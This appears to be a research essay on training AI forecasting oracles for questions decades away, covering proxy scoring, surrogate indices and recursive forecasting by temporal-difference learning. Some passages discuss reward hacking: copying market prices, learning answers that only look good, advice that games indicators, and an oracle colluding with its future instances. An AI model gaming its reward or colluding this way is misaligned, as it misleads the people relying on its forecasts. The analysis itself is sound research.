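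Some methods combine the price and the outcome in one label. Lee and colleagues describe a rule, from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, that accepts any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. If the event does not happen, forecasts from 45% to 60% do. A forecast of 60% counts as correct either way, so a model rewarded by this rule could always succeed by copying the market price if it could see it.

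A weighted average avoids this, but it reduces the bias only in proportion to the weight on outcomes. With 80% of the weight on the price and 20% on the outcome, a shared bias of 0.05 falls to 0.04. Lee and colleagues also suggest showing the model the market price as part of the question. If the developer then trains on outcomes, the model can learn when to depart from the price. This seems the most promising of the combinations, but it needs both a market and a resolution, and the council has neither.

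### Scoring against a crowd's average

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that when a proxy such as a crowd forecast replaces the outcome, the squared-error score remains strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. An unbiased proxy may still never equal the true probability exactly.

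They tested the idea on people, using 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The proxy was the crowd's average forecast after a correction called extremizing, which moves an average ȳ away from 50%:

proxy = ȳ² / (ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²)

The correction is needed because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely. Someone who sees one toss come up heads should give a 68% chance of heads on the next. If two people each see a different toss and both say 68%, the chance given both tosses is 76%. If they saw the same toss, it is still 68%.

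This matters a great deal for rare events. If the council's hydrologists give an average of 17%, the formula turns it into 4%. That might be reasonable if each of them had independent evidence that the wall would hold. It would be a serious error if they all relied on the same flood map, and we can't tell from the average which is the case. The exponent of 2 came from earlier seasons of the same tournament, and there is no reason to expect it to suit hydrologists.

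Witkowski and colleagues tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters, using 210 pairs who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. They estimate that with 30 questions, the proxy score identified the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, while the ordinary Brier score, which used the outcomes, did so 82% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better because single outcomes are noisy. With more questions, it did worse than the Brier score and seemed to level off at a lower rate, as one would expect if it had a small bias.

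There is little evidence on whether such scores make people forecast better. Lehmann (2025), *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 reward schemes, including reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecast. In one experiment it describes, on low-probability events, proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did, compared with simply asking. In another, on the box-office revenue of Australian films, people scored against the group's median were much less accurate than people scored against real revenue, though one set of films may have been harder to forecast. People have to understand a scheme before its incentives can affect them, but training updates a model according to the reward whether or not the model understands the scheme, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well proxy labels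 would train an oracle.

### Correcting a label with a known error rate

A biased label is still usable if the developer knows how often it is wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a correction for yes-or-no labels. Let y be the true outcome and z the label. Let a be the miss rate, the chance that z = 0 when y = 1, and let b be the false-alarm rate, the chance that z = 1 when y = 0. If S(q, y) is any strictly proper score, the developer uses the following score instead:

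- if z = 1: [(1 − b) · S(q, 1) − a · S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)
- if z = 0: [(1 − a) · S(q, 0) − b · S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

To check this, suppose the event happens. The label is then 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a. Averaging the two scores with these weights cancels the S(q, 0) terms and leaves S(q, 1). If the event does not happen, the average is S(q, 0). So the forecaster receives, on average, the score that the true outcome would have given it.

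With the Brier score, the correction has the same effect on training as replacing z with the label (z − b)/(1 − a − b). Suppose engineers classify flood defences as likely or unlikely to fail, miss 20% of the failures (a = 0.2) and give false alarms for 10% of the defences that hold (b = 0.1). If 17% of defences fail, the engineers will flag 21.9% of all defences, and a model trained directly on their verdicts will learn to predict a 21.9% chance of failure. The corrected labels are 1.29 for a flagged defence and −0.14 for the others. Their average is 0.17, the true failure rate, although the labels themselves aren't probabilities.

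The correction is most valuable for rare events. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1% to 5% in a project that used web searches to determine how questions had resolved. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and yes and no outcomes are each mislabeled 3% of the time, about 3.9% of the labels will be yes, and the model will learn a probability almost four times too high.

Removing the bias makes the score noisier. In the engineers example, the score's variance is about 2.5 times what it would be with real outcomes, so the developer needs about 2.5 times as many questions. If the engineers missed 40% of failures and gave false alarms in 40% of the other cases, the factor would be about 44. If the two rates add up to 1, the label carries no information and no correction is possible.

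The developer also has to know the error rates. If the engineers' false-alarm rate is 15% and the developer assumes 10%, the model will learn 23% instead of 17%. For twenty-year verdicts, the only direct way to measure the rates is to look up assessments from 2006 or earlier and see what happened to the walls, but engineering methods have changed since then. Liu and colleagues also require the label's errors to be independent of the forecaster's evidence, given the outcome, so the correction fails if the engineers and the oracle read the same outdated flood map.

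*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that the error rates can sometimes be estimated without any outcomes. Three forecasters answer each of many similar questions, and the developer measures how often one of them says yes, how often two agree on yes, and how often all three do. These frequencies give three equations, which can be solved for the two error rates and the share of events that happen. The developer also has to know whether that share is above or below one half, because otherwise honest forecasters would look the same as forecasters who all reported the opposite of what they believed. The method fails if the forecasters share misleading information, because their shared mistakes then look like accuracy.

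Liu and colleagues tested the full method on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that its scores reflected true accuracy better than those of other methods that use no outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that collected forecasts about whether scientific findings would hold up, used surrogate scores for claims that nobody was going to test. It concedes that, without the true outcomes, it "cannot claim too much" about whether it had found the best experts.

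### The ceiling set by the crowd

Lee and colleagues warn that it is hard for a model trained only on market prices to outperform the market. The model can be more accurate than individual prices whose errors are random, but it learns any error the crowd makes on every similar question. It may also lack information the traders have.

AI systems have nevertheless caught up with good human crowds. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is consistent with the ceiling because the systems it describes do more than copy human forecasts. They are built on general language models, use extra data sources and have several models debate the answer. One of the companies, FutureSearch, bets on questions where its AI's forecast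 differs from the market's. A system that had only learned to copy the market could not do this profitably.

It is still unclear how good these systems are. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct comparison by Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

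This near-parity weakens the case for crowd labels. Training on a good crowd's forecasts will usually improve a weak model, but it could harm a model that is already as good as the crowd, particularly on questions where the two disagree and the model is right. However, the parity has been shown only at short horizons. For example, all 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament concerned events between January and May of that year.

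### Looking up the answer

A model that can search the web may find the crowd's forecast and report it. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model that read the page could match the crowd without doing any forecasting. ForecastBench compares models with the human crowd on questions that have not yet resolved, so a model could get close to a perfect score on those questions by copying the relevant market's forecast.

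The effect is worse in training, because the easiest way to earn a reward for matching a price is to find the price. The model would then learn to search for markets instead of learning about the world. This skill would be useless to the council, because there is unlikely to be a market price for one city's flood wall. Prediction markets cover what interests their users. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency and sport, while Manifold includes questions such as whether a user will go to the gym today.

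Levy searched his 1,024 summaries for this problem and found the market price, or a figure close to it, in eight. Four of these were in the set behind his main results. He calculates that they could have changed the difference between two models by at most 0.039, but he averages the effect over all 512 questions, while the scores came from only the last 128. If all four were among those 128, the limit would be 0.156. This is still less than the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the trained models and Claude, so the leak cannot account for the result.

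Blocking market sites, as Afifi and colleagues did, reduces the problem. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the model improves on it. This works well for testing against outcomes, but it can't work when the crowd's forecast is the label, because no forecast can then score better than the crowd's.

### Prices for events decades away

Even if a market on the river existed, its price could be far from the probability that any trader believes. Traders tie up their money until the contract pays, and at 4% interest a dollar paid in nineteen years is worth about 47 cents today. Suppose every trader believes that the chance of a flood is 17%, and the market pays no interest on deposits. A contract that pays a dollar if the river floods is then worth 8 cents to them. The opposite contract is worth 39 cents, so they will buy it only when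 the flood contract costs more than 61 cents. At any price between 8 and 61 cents, nobody has a reason to trade. For a contract that pays in 90 days, the range is only 16.8 to 17.8 cents.

So a price of 40 cents on the nineteen-year contract could persist even if every trader considered it much too high. A market that paid interest would narrow this range. Platforms that use points instead of money avoid the interest problem, but a forecaster in 2026 has little reason to care about points awarded in 2046. Witkowski and colleagues similarly doubt that many forecasters would have the patience for a question on whether people will reach Mars by 2030, or would trust the platform to still exist by then.

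### When expert panels disagree

Panels are often the only source of labels for questions that cover decades, and well-qualified panels can give very different answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated long-range risks and tried to persuade each other. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the difference. A developer who trained an oracle on the experts' forecasts would get an extinction estimate six times as high as one who trained it on the superforecasters', and adding more people to either panel would not resolve the disagreement.

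Superforecasters' records also cover periods much shorter than the council's horizon. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is less than a twentieth of the council's horizon.

Experts can also err consistently in one direction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. An oracle trained on that panel's forecasts would have learned the same underestimate, and its agreement with the experts would have made it look accurate.

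Taking one median across groups hides disagreement between them. If hydrologists give the flood a 30% chance and superforecasters give it 10%, an oracle trained on the median will give the council a figure of 20%, which neither group may believe. The developer could instead train the oracle to predict each group's answer separately. This would not show which group was right, but the council would see that the decision about the wall depends on whom it trusts.

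## Short-term indicators and later human judgement as stand-ins

Hydrologists and superforecasters may disagree about the flood for nineteen years, but within three winters both groups will know how high the river has risen. A developer can use an early measurement like this, which statisticians call a surrogate, in place of the outcome. Doctors, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for a cancer patient's survival. To use a surrogate as a training signal, the developer has to know how well it predicts the outcome.

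### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate this from old cases. Their method needs two sets of data. The old cases include early indicators S, background characteristics X and the late outcome Y. The new cases include S and X, and show who received some treatment, such as job training, but their outcomes are still years away. From the old cases, the method estimates

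μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is the average late outcome among old cases with the same short-term indicators and background. The developer computes it for each new case and uses it as if it were the outcome.

For the council's river, the old cases could be river cities with records from 1988 to 2007. Let S be whether the water came within 30 centimetres of the top of the wall, or over it, in the first three years. Suppose it did in 20% of the cities, and that 57% of those cities had an overtopping within nineteen years, compared with 7% of the rest. At the end of 2029, the developer would score the oracle's forecast against a label of 0.57 if the water has come that high and 0.07 if it has not.

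These labels average 0.17, just as the outcomes would, but their variance is 0.04 instead of 0.14. The developer therefore gets a less noisy signal sixteen years sooner.

### What the index assumes

Athey and colleagues prove that the index gives the correct average treatment effect if three assumptions hold. All three are doubtful in the flood example.

**Unconfoundedness** means that, among new cases with the same background, nothing that affects the outcome also influences who gets the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this, but cities raise their flood walls where they expect floods, so a simple comparison could make higher walls look useless. If the council only wants a forecast for the existing wall, it doesn't need this assumption because there is no treatment to compare.

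**Surrogacy** means that once you know the indicators and the background, also knowing who got the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome. River levels fail this test because raising the wall doesn't change them, so an index built on them would show no benefit from the wall. The gap between the highest water and the top of the wall is a better indicator, but it would miss a raised wall that starts to sink into soft ground after 2029.

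Surrogacy also matters for a plain forecast, because the oracle's own evidence takes the place of the treatment. Suppose the oracle has read a plan to build thousands of houses upstream in 2035, which raises the true chance of overtopping from 17% to 25%. The houses cannot affect the river before 2030, so the label still averages 17%, and the oracle gets its best expected score by answering 17%. Training on this index would teach the oracle to ignore anything that takes effect only after the indicators are measured. This is probably the method's most serious weakness for questions that cover decades.

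**Comparability** means that the indicators predict the outcome equally well in the old and new cases. If 70% of cities with a near-overtopping now go on to flood because the climate is warmer, a label of 0.57 is too low. The new indicators must also fall within the range of the old ones. If the river rises higher than any in the old records, those records can't be used to estimate the chance of a flood.

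Athey and colleagues also show that it is impossible to tell from the two sets of data alone whether the assumptions hold. Testing them requires cases in which the treatment, the indicators and the late outcome are all known.

### A nine-year test

Athey and colleagues used data from GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients at random. They treated Riverside as the new cases and three other locations as the old ones. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. An index built on the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records predicted 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect later faded.

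This result is impressive, but the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it. An index built on three quarters would have predicted 4.2 points, and only the later data showed that six quarters were enough. Comparability also failed a direct test. People in Riverside had long-run employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with similar early records, a small difference but too large to attribute to chance. The data are consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points without assuming comparability, and from −18.6 to +12.4 points without assuming surrogacy.

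Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, most of whom thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, an early measurement of the outcome itself.

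For the river, that would be overtopping within three years, and the experts said this kind of indicator works badly for rare, one-time events. Such indicators also have short horizons. In a long advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, effects after one year could be more than double those at two months.

### Paying people to invent indicators

Old records help little with questions about something new, such as a technology that did not exist twenty years ago. In his talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, which he presented as unfinished work, Tereick proposes having people supply both the indicators and their link to the outcome. He defines a short-term proxy as a question that resolves early and is related to the long-term question.

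He suggests that domain experts write the proxies and forecasters supply the probabilities. An outsider may never think to ask about water seeping under a wall, but may give a good probability once a hydrologist has raised the question. The forecasters estimate the chance that the proxy resolves yes, and the chance of the long-term event if it does and if it doesn't.

These three numbers determine the proxy's sensitivity (how often it resolves yes when the long-term event happens) and its specificity (how often it resolves no when the event does not happen). A perfect proxy would score 100% on both. In practice there is a trade-off, and a question that is not very useful can easily score 100% on one of them. The table compares two proxies for the flood, assuming a 3% chance of overtopping before 2030 and the other numbers as above.

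| Proxy question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the river overtop before 2030? | 18% | 100% | 12% |
| Will it come within 30 cm of the top, or over it, before 2030? | 67% | 90% | 26% |

The last column is the basis for one of Tereick's two ways to pay the expert who wrote the question. It shows the value of information, measured here as the expected reduction in the logarithmic penalty for the long-term forecast once the proxy has resolved. An honest forecaster with probability p has an expected penalty of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.456 at 17%. Learning whether there was a near-overtopping lowers this to 0.340 on average. The organiser can pay the expert as soon as the forecasts are in, before even the proxy resolves.

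The other way is to reward the expert when forecasters' disagreement shrinks. Suppose one forecaster gives the flood a 30% chance and another gives it 10%, but both say they would change their forecast to about 57% after a near-overtopping. If it happens, their disagreement disappears and the expert earns the full reward. The organiser has to wait for the proxy to resolve but doesn't have to choose how to average the forecasts. Tereick had conjectured that the two rewards would be equivalent, but found that they are not.

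The forecasters need an incentive too, and nobody can score their conditional forecasts for decades. Tereick adapts a scheme that compares each forecaster with two others drawn at random. The scheme penalizes the first forecaster if whichever of the two is closer to them on the proxy is not also closer on the conditional forecast. This reward can be calculated without knowing the outcome, but it depends on assumptions about what the forecasters know.

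The proposal seems useful for finding questions worth watching. It is a weaker training signal than an index fitted to real outcomes, because the link between proxy and outcome is itself a forecast. If the forecasters all wrongly believe that a proxy is informative, the expert gets paid and the oracle learns the same error.

### Verdicts after longer thought

Some of the council's questions, such as whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, have no outcome for an indicator to predict. A possible stand-in is the verdict people would reach after weeks of study, or the one they will reach looking back in 2036. A polished answer should sway these verdicts less than it sways a quick rating. But they are expensive, and the later ones still take years to arrive.

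In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict people's slow judgements from many fast ones and a small number of slow ones. Volunteers gave probabilities for two kinds of statement. For estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, they answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer over another 60 seconds and again over another 180. For claims by American politicians, they could search the web, and the three successive periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected over 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people and trained models to predict the final probability that a given person would state.

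| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model, with all slow judgements in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model, with about 97% of those slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |

On estimation, the best model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing 50% with nearly all the slow judgements removed, which supports the idea somewhat. On political claims, the models had little advantage to begin with. One of the best models ignored the question's content and the person's identity, so it had no basis for predicting answers to a question that nobody had answered yet.

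Evans and colleagues consider the data a poor test of the idea. Slow judgements were only a little more accurate than fast ones, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn from. Current language models would presumably make much better use of the questions' content. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

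Six minutes is also far less time than an inquiry into a flood wall would take. Even if fast judgements predict slow ones well at first, they could stop doing so once an oracle is trained on those predictions. Like the model that Wen and colleagues trained, the oracle could learn to give answers that look good at first glance but fail on closer study.

A panel in 2036 would have ten more winters of evidence, but it might also judge the advice by the outcome. If a flood came in 2031, the panel would probably call a forecast of 17% a mistake, though floods with a 17% chance sometimes happen.

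### When the indicator improves and the outcome worsens

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from medicine. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs would save lives, in patients whose extra beats they had already suppressed. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. One-year survival was 90% on the drugs and 95% on the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

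An index fitted to untreated patients would have predicted that the drugs save lives. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) give a likely explanation for why that prediction would have been wrong. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in tissue with a poor blood supply this can start dangerous rhythms. The drug therefore affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure, which violates surrogacy. They also argue that the result applies mainly to patients like those in the trial, most of whom had had a heart attack within the past month.

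Missing data can hide such a failure. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of another heart-rhythm drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on the placebo. Among the patients still available for measurement, 8% of those on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% on the placebo, and the researchers called the drug effective. A developer who counted near-overtoppings only at walls still standing would make a similar mistake.

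Reversals also happen on online platforms. Facebook switched off some of its measures against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active.

In these examples the link broke as a side effect, but it can also break because somebody targets the indicator. One expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a company that notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

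Training does the same to an oracle that gives advice. Suppose the developer rewards advice according to how low the river stays over the next three winters. Dredging the riverbed lowers the river at once, although silt gradually returns, while raising the wall does not lower it at all. Training would then favour answers that recommend dredging, even if a higher wall would protect the city better in 2045. Athey and colleagues recommend using several indicators, since a treatment is less likely to distort all of them. Adding the gap between the water and the top of the wall would help here, because a higher wall widens that gap, but dredging also widens it for a few years.

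### Finding out whether the link has broken

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long-run experiments, though even a few are very informative. Athey and colleagues' test for surrogacy needs old cases with known treatments and outcomes. It checks whether the treatment still helps to predict the outcome after accounting for the indicators. A developer could run a similar test on an oracle's forecasts for old questions, provided that the oracle has no access to the answers. If the forecasts help to predict the outcomes even after accounting for the index, they contain information that training on the index would teach the oracle to ignore.

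The developer can also keep one indicator, such as a survey of silt on the riverbed, out of the reward. If the rewarded indicators improve while this one gets worse, the oracle's advice is probably improving those indicators without helping the city.

The developer can also check the index against later measurements. Suppose it follows 1,000 rivers like the council's. By the end of 2029, about 200 will have had a near-overtopping, and 30 of these will have overtopped. If the index is right and each river's yearly risk stays constant, about 20 of the other 170 should overtop in the following three years, along with about 11 of the 800 that had no near-overtopping. Thirty overtoppings among the 800 would be strong evidence that the index had stopped working, unless a single storm had caused most of them. With only 100 rivers, the expected numbers are two and one, and the developer could easily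 miss even a badly broken index.

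## Scoring a forecast against the oracle's own later forecast

An indicator such as the river's height in 2029 misses anything that has not yet affected the river, like the houses planned upstream for 2035. A forecast that the oracle makes in 2029 can avoid this gap, because the oracle can consider the river's height, the housing plans and whatever else it has learned by then. Lee and colleagues suggested such forecasts as labels for questions that have no market. In Arun's proposal, recursive forecasting, the oracle makes a chain of forecasts, and the developer scores each one against the next and only the last against the outcome.

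### A chain of twelve forecasts

Suppose the council asks on 1 January 2027 whether the river will pass its flood-warning mark in December. The oracle resembles the fictional Requiem, in that only rewards arriving within about a month influence its answers. The developer would proceed as follows:

- On 1 January, the developer explains the scoring to the oracle and asks what probability it will give on 1 February. The oracle answers 10%.
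- On 1 February, the developer asks what probability it will give on 1 March. The oracle answers 12%, so the January forecast receives a Brier penalty of (0.10 − 0.12)² = 0.0004, and the developer trains the oracle on that result.
- The developer repeats this every month until 1 December, when the question is about the river itself.
- On 1 January 2028, the developer scores the December forecast against what the river did.

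Each of the twelve forecasts earns its reward within a month, although the first concerns an event up to a year away.

A comment on the forum post *higher order forecasts* proposes much the same method for human forecasters and questions about 2050. A reply notes that ordinary markets should already work this way, since a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then. But an oracle, unlike a trader, has no money to tie up for nineteen years, so a chain of its forecasts avoids the distortion in long-dated prices.

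### Why the honest probability is the best answer

Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), pₜ the forecast in month t, and Iₜ everything the oracle knows in that month. The developer scores the December forecast against Y, so the best December forecast is the honest probability, E[Y | I₁₂]. Now take any earlier month and suppose that the next forecast will be honest, so that pₜ₊₁ = E[Y | Iₜ₊₁]. As with a market price used as a label, the oracle minimises its expected Brier penalty by reporting the average of what the next forecast might be. That average is

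E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[E[Y | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ] = E[Y | Iₜ]

which is the honest probability of the final outcome. Honesty is therefore best in December, which makes it best in November, and so on back to January.

For example, suppose that on 1 November there is a 25% chance that the month will be wet. The honest December forecast would be 25% after a wet month and 5% after a dry one. The average is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%, which is the honest forecast on 1 November. The December forecast has a variance of 0.0075 as a label for the November forecast, compared with 0.09 for the outcome.

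The proof holds only if the later forecaster still knows everything the earlier one knew. Suppose the oracle reads a document in January saying that a sluice gate will be out of service in December, which raises the true chance to 25%. If that document is missing from the evidence in February, the February forecast will be 10%, and the January forecast that scores best will also be 10%. Training would then teach the oracle to ignore a fact that would have improved its expected score against the actual outcome. The developer would have to carefully pass on the old evidence over nineteen years and many successive models.

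Arun makes the argument less formally. If the oracle can foresee a mistake in its next forecast, the next forecaster has a reason not to make that mistake, so the best strategy for every forecaster is to aim at the truth. This assumes the later forecaster is at least as good as the earlier one at spotting the mistake.

### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the first formal results for methods that learn from the change from one prediction to the next. Samuel's checkers program had used such a method as early as 1959. Sutton's example is a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the prediction is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference (TD) method immediately raises its predictions for days like Monday. An ordinary method waits until Saturday, then raises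 or lowers them depending on whether it rained.

Arun gives the TD update in its usual modern form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the prediction in situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received in between, γ discounts later rewards, and α is the learning rate. In a chain of forecasts, r = 0 and γ = 1, so the update moves each forecast a fraction α of the way towards the next one. With α = 0.1, Monday's 50% becomes 52.5%. For the last forecast, the outcome replaces V(s′).

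Sutton relates this to ordinary training by writing the total error of a forecast as a sum of changes:

Y − pₜ = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + … + (Y − p₁₂)

Adjusting each forecast by all the later changes is equivalent to training on outcomes. The method closest to recursive forecasting uses only the first change. A parameter λ interpolates between the two, from λ = 1 for training on outcomes to λ = 0 for training on the next forecast alone.

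A later forecast can be a better label than the truth, even though it may be mistaken. Sutton explains this with a board game. A player reaches a new position, moves from there to one that loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. Training on the outcome would treat the new position as a winning one. A TD method would treat it as a bad one, which is probably right, because the win was luck. But if the bad position loses except when the player arrives from the new one, the TD method rates the new position too low, for the same reason as with the forgotten sluice gate.

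How much TD learning helps depends on the problem. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) studied an artificial process with 120 steps in which many paths cross. TD estimates had about a fifth of the squared error of estimates from final results. For the difference between two starting points, the TD error was up to a hundred times smaller and did not grow with the horizon. But *TD or not TD* (2018) found that deep networks trained on final results over a limited horizon coped well with delayed rewards and were more stable than TD when rewards were noisy.

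Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, tested the idea on small language models that had to classify a text after reading only part of it. They used the logarithmic score and chose λ separately for each task. The method had the best accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons. On one set of texts, models trained only on the final label had to be about ten times larger to match it. The best values of λ for whole texts were between 0.8 and 0.98, so looking only one step ahead was not ideal. Classifying a partly read text is also very different from forecasting whether a river will rise.

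### What one year could teach about nineteen

TD learning gets its advantage from combining pieces of different histories, which could help the council a great deal. Suppose the oracle is asked about many rivers, with deadlines from one to nineteen years away. After one year, the developer can train the one-year forecasts on outcomes, then the two-year forecasts on the improved one-year forecasts, and so on up to nineteen years. If every river has a 1% chance of overtopping each year, the one-year forecasts settle at 1%. The two-year forecasts settle at 1.99%, which is 1% for the first year plus 99% of 1% for the second. The nineteen-year forecasts reach 17%.

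As with short questions, though, one year's floods contain no evidence about conditions in 2040. If the yearly chance will rise steadily from 1% to 2%, the correct nineteen-year forecast is about 25%, but the chain only passes back the oracle's own assumptions about the 2040s. If the oracle wrongly expected no change, its earlier and later forecasts would keep agreeing until floods became more frequent.

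### Keeping the later forecast fixed

The developer must score each forecast only against the next one, without also rewarding the later forecast for agreeing with the earlier one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) shows that if training adjusts both predictions to bring them together, the prediction that scores best is halfway between the previous one and the expected next one. After a wet November, the oracle would then move from 10% to 17.5% instead of the honest 25%. Nikulkov avoids this by treating the later prediction as a fixed target. His models predict the final rating of a partly written response, and even with the fixed target, their predictions only approximately matched the average of what came later.

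An oracle that cared about the rewards of its other forecasts would have the same incentive to react too slowly, even if the developer kept each target fixed. Arun mentions that an oracle might learn to collude with its future instances in a way like this, but is unsure how serious the risk is. Whether short reward steps remove an oracle's longer-range motives is a separate question.

### Training a skill or drawing it out

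Sutton's methods train a system that starts out unable to predict, whereas Arun mainly aims to draw out a skill the system already has, as Requiem did. In principle, the developer could explain the chain to such a model and get better forecasts before any training on them, because the model would now expect its reward for accuracy to come within a month.

This method works only on a system that is trying to earn reward. Arun notes that if Requiem's polished answers came from a desire to please its user, a new reward scheme would not by itself change them. Training Requiem under the scheme could still help. Such training could also improve a model that forecasts badly, in which case the method becomes ordinary TD learning.

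### How a small bias grows along the chain

Suppose the oracle has a slight preference for high probabilities, worth b·p to it when it states p. Let m be the average forecast it expects next month. Under the Brier score, it maximises

−(p − m)² + b·p

and the best report is p = m + b/2. The December forecast is therefore too high by b/2. The November forecaster expects this and adds another b/2, and so on. With b = 0.02 and a true probability of 10%, twelve steps of one percentage point bring the January forecast to 22%.

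Under the logarithmic score, the oracle maximises m·ln p + (1 − m)·ln(1 − p) + b·p, so the best report satisfies p − m = b·p(1 − p). Each step therefore multiplies the odds by about eᵇ. Twelve steps raise the odds from 1/9 by a factor of e^0.24, or 1.27, so the January forecast is about 12%.

| Question | Honest forecast | Steps | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning mark in December, monthly chain | 10% | 12 | 22% | 12% |
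| Flood before 2046, yearly chain | 17% | 19 | 36% | 23% |
| Flood before 2046, monthly chain | 17% | 228 | 100% | 95% |

The last column assumes little news arrives along the way, and news would make those biases smaller. The table still shows why a developer should use as few steps as the oracle's short reward horizon allows.

The logarithmic score limits this kind of bias much better than the Brier score does here. Arun writes that the bias compounds linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the logarithmic score, which is correct if "exponentially" refers to the odds, but makes the logarithmic score sound worse. For the same b, one step moves the forecast by at most b/4 under the logarithmic score, compared with b/2 under the Brier score. Part of this difference comes from how the scores are scaled. Doubling the Brier penalty would make the two scores equally steep near 50%,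 and the January forecast would then be 16% instead of 22%.

A bias grows along the chain only if it affects every step. If the oracle only misjudges the river and would say 15% in December, its earlier forecasts will also be 15%, however long the chain is.

Training can correct the growing kind of bias because it causes a detectable drift in the forecasts. Under the Brier score, the biased forecasts fall by an average of one percentage point a month, whereas honest forecasts would show no average drift. If monthly changes have a variance of 0.0075, as in the November example, the drift equals two standard errors after about 300 independent changes. A developer running 300 questions in parallel would have these within a month. Training then pushes each forecast down towards the next one, and the last towards the frequency of real events. The targets for earlier forecasts improve as the later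 forecasts do.

This works because the reward does not include the oracle's preference. If the developer's grader added a little to the reward for alarming forecasts, training would strengthen the bias instead of removing it.

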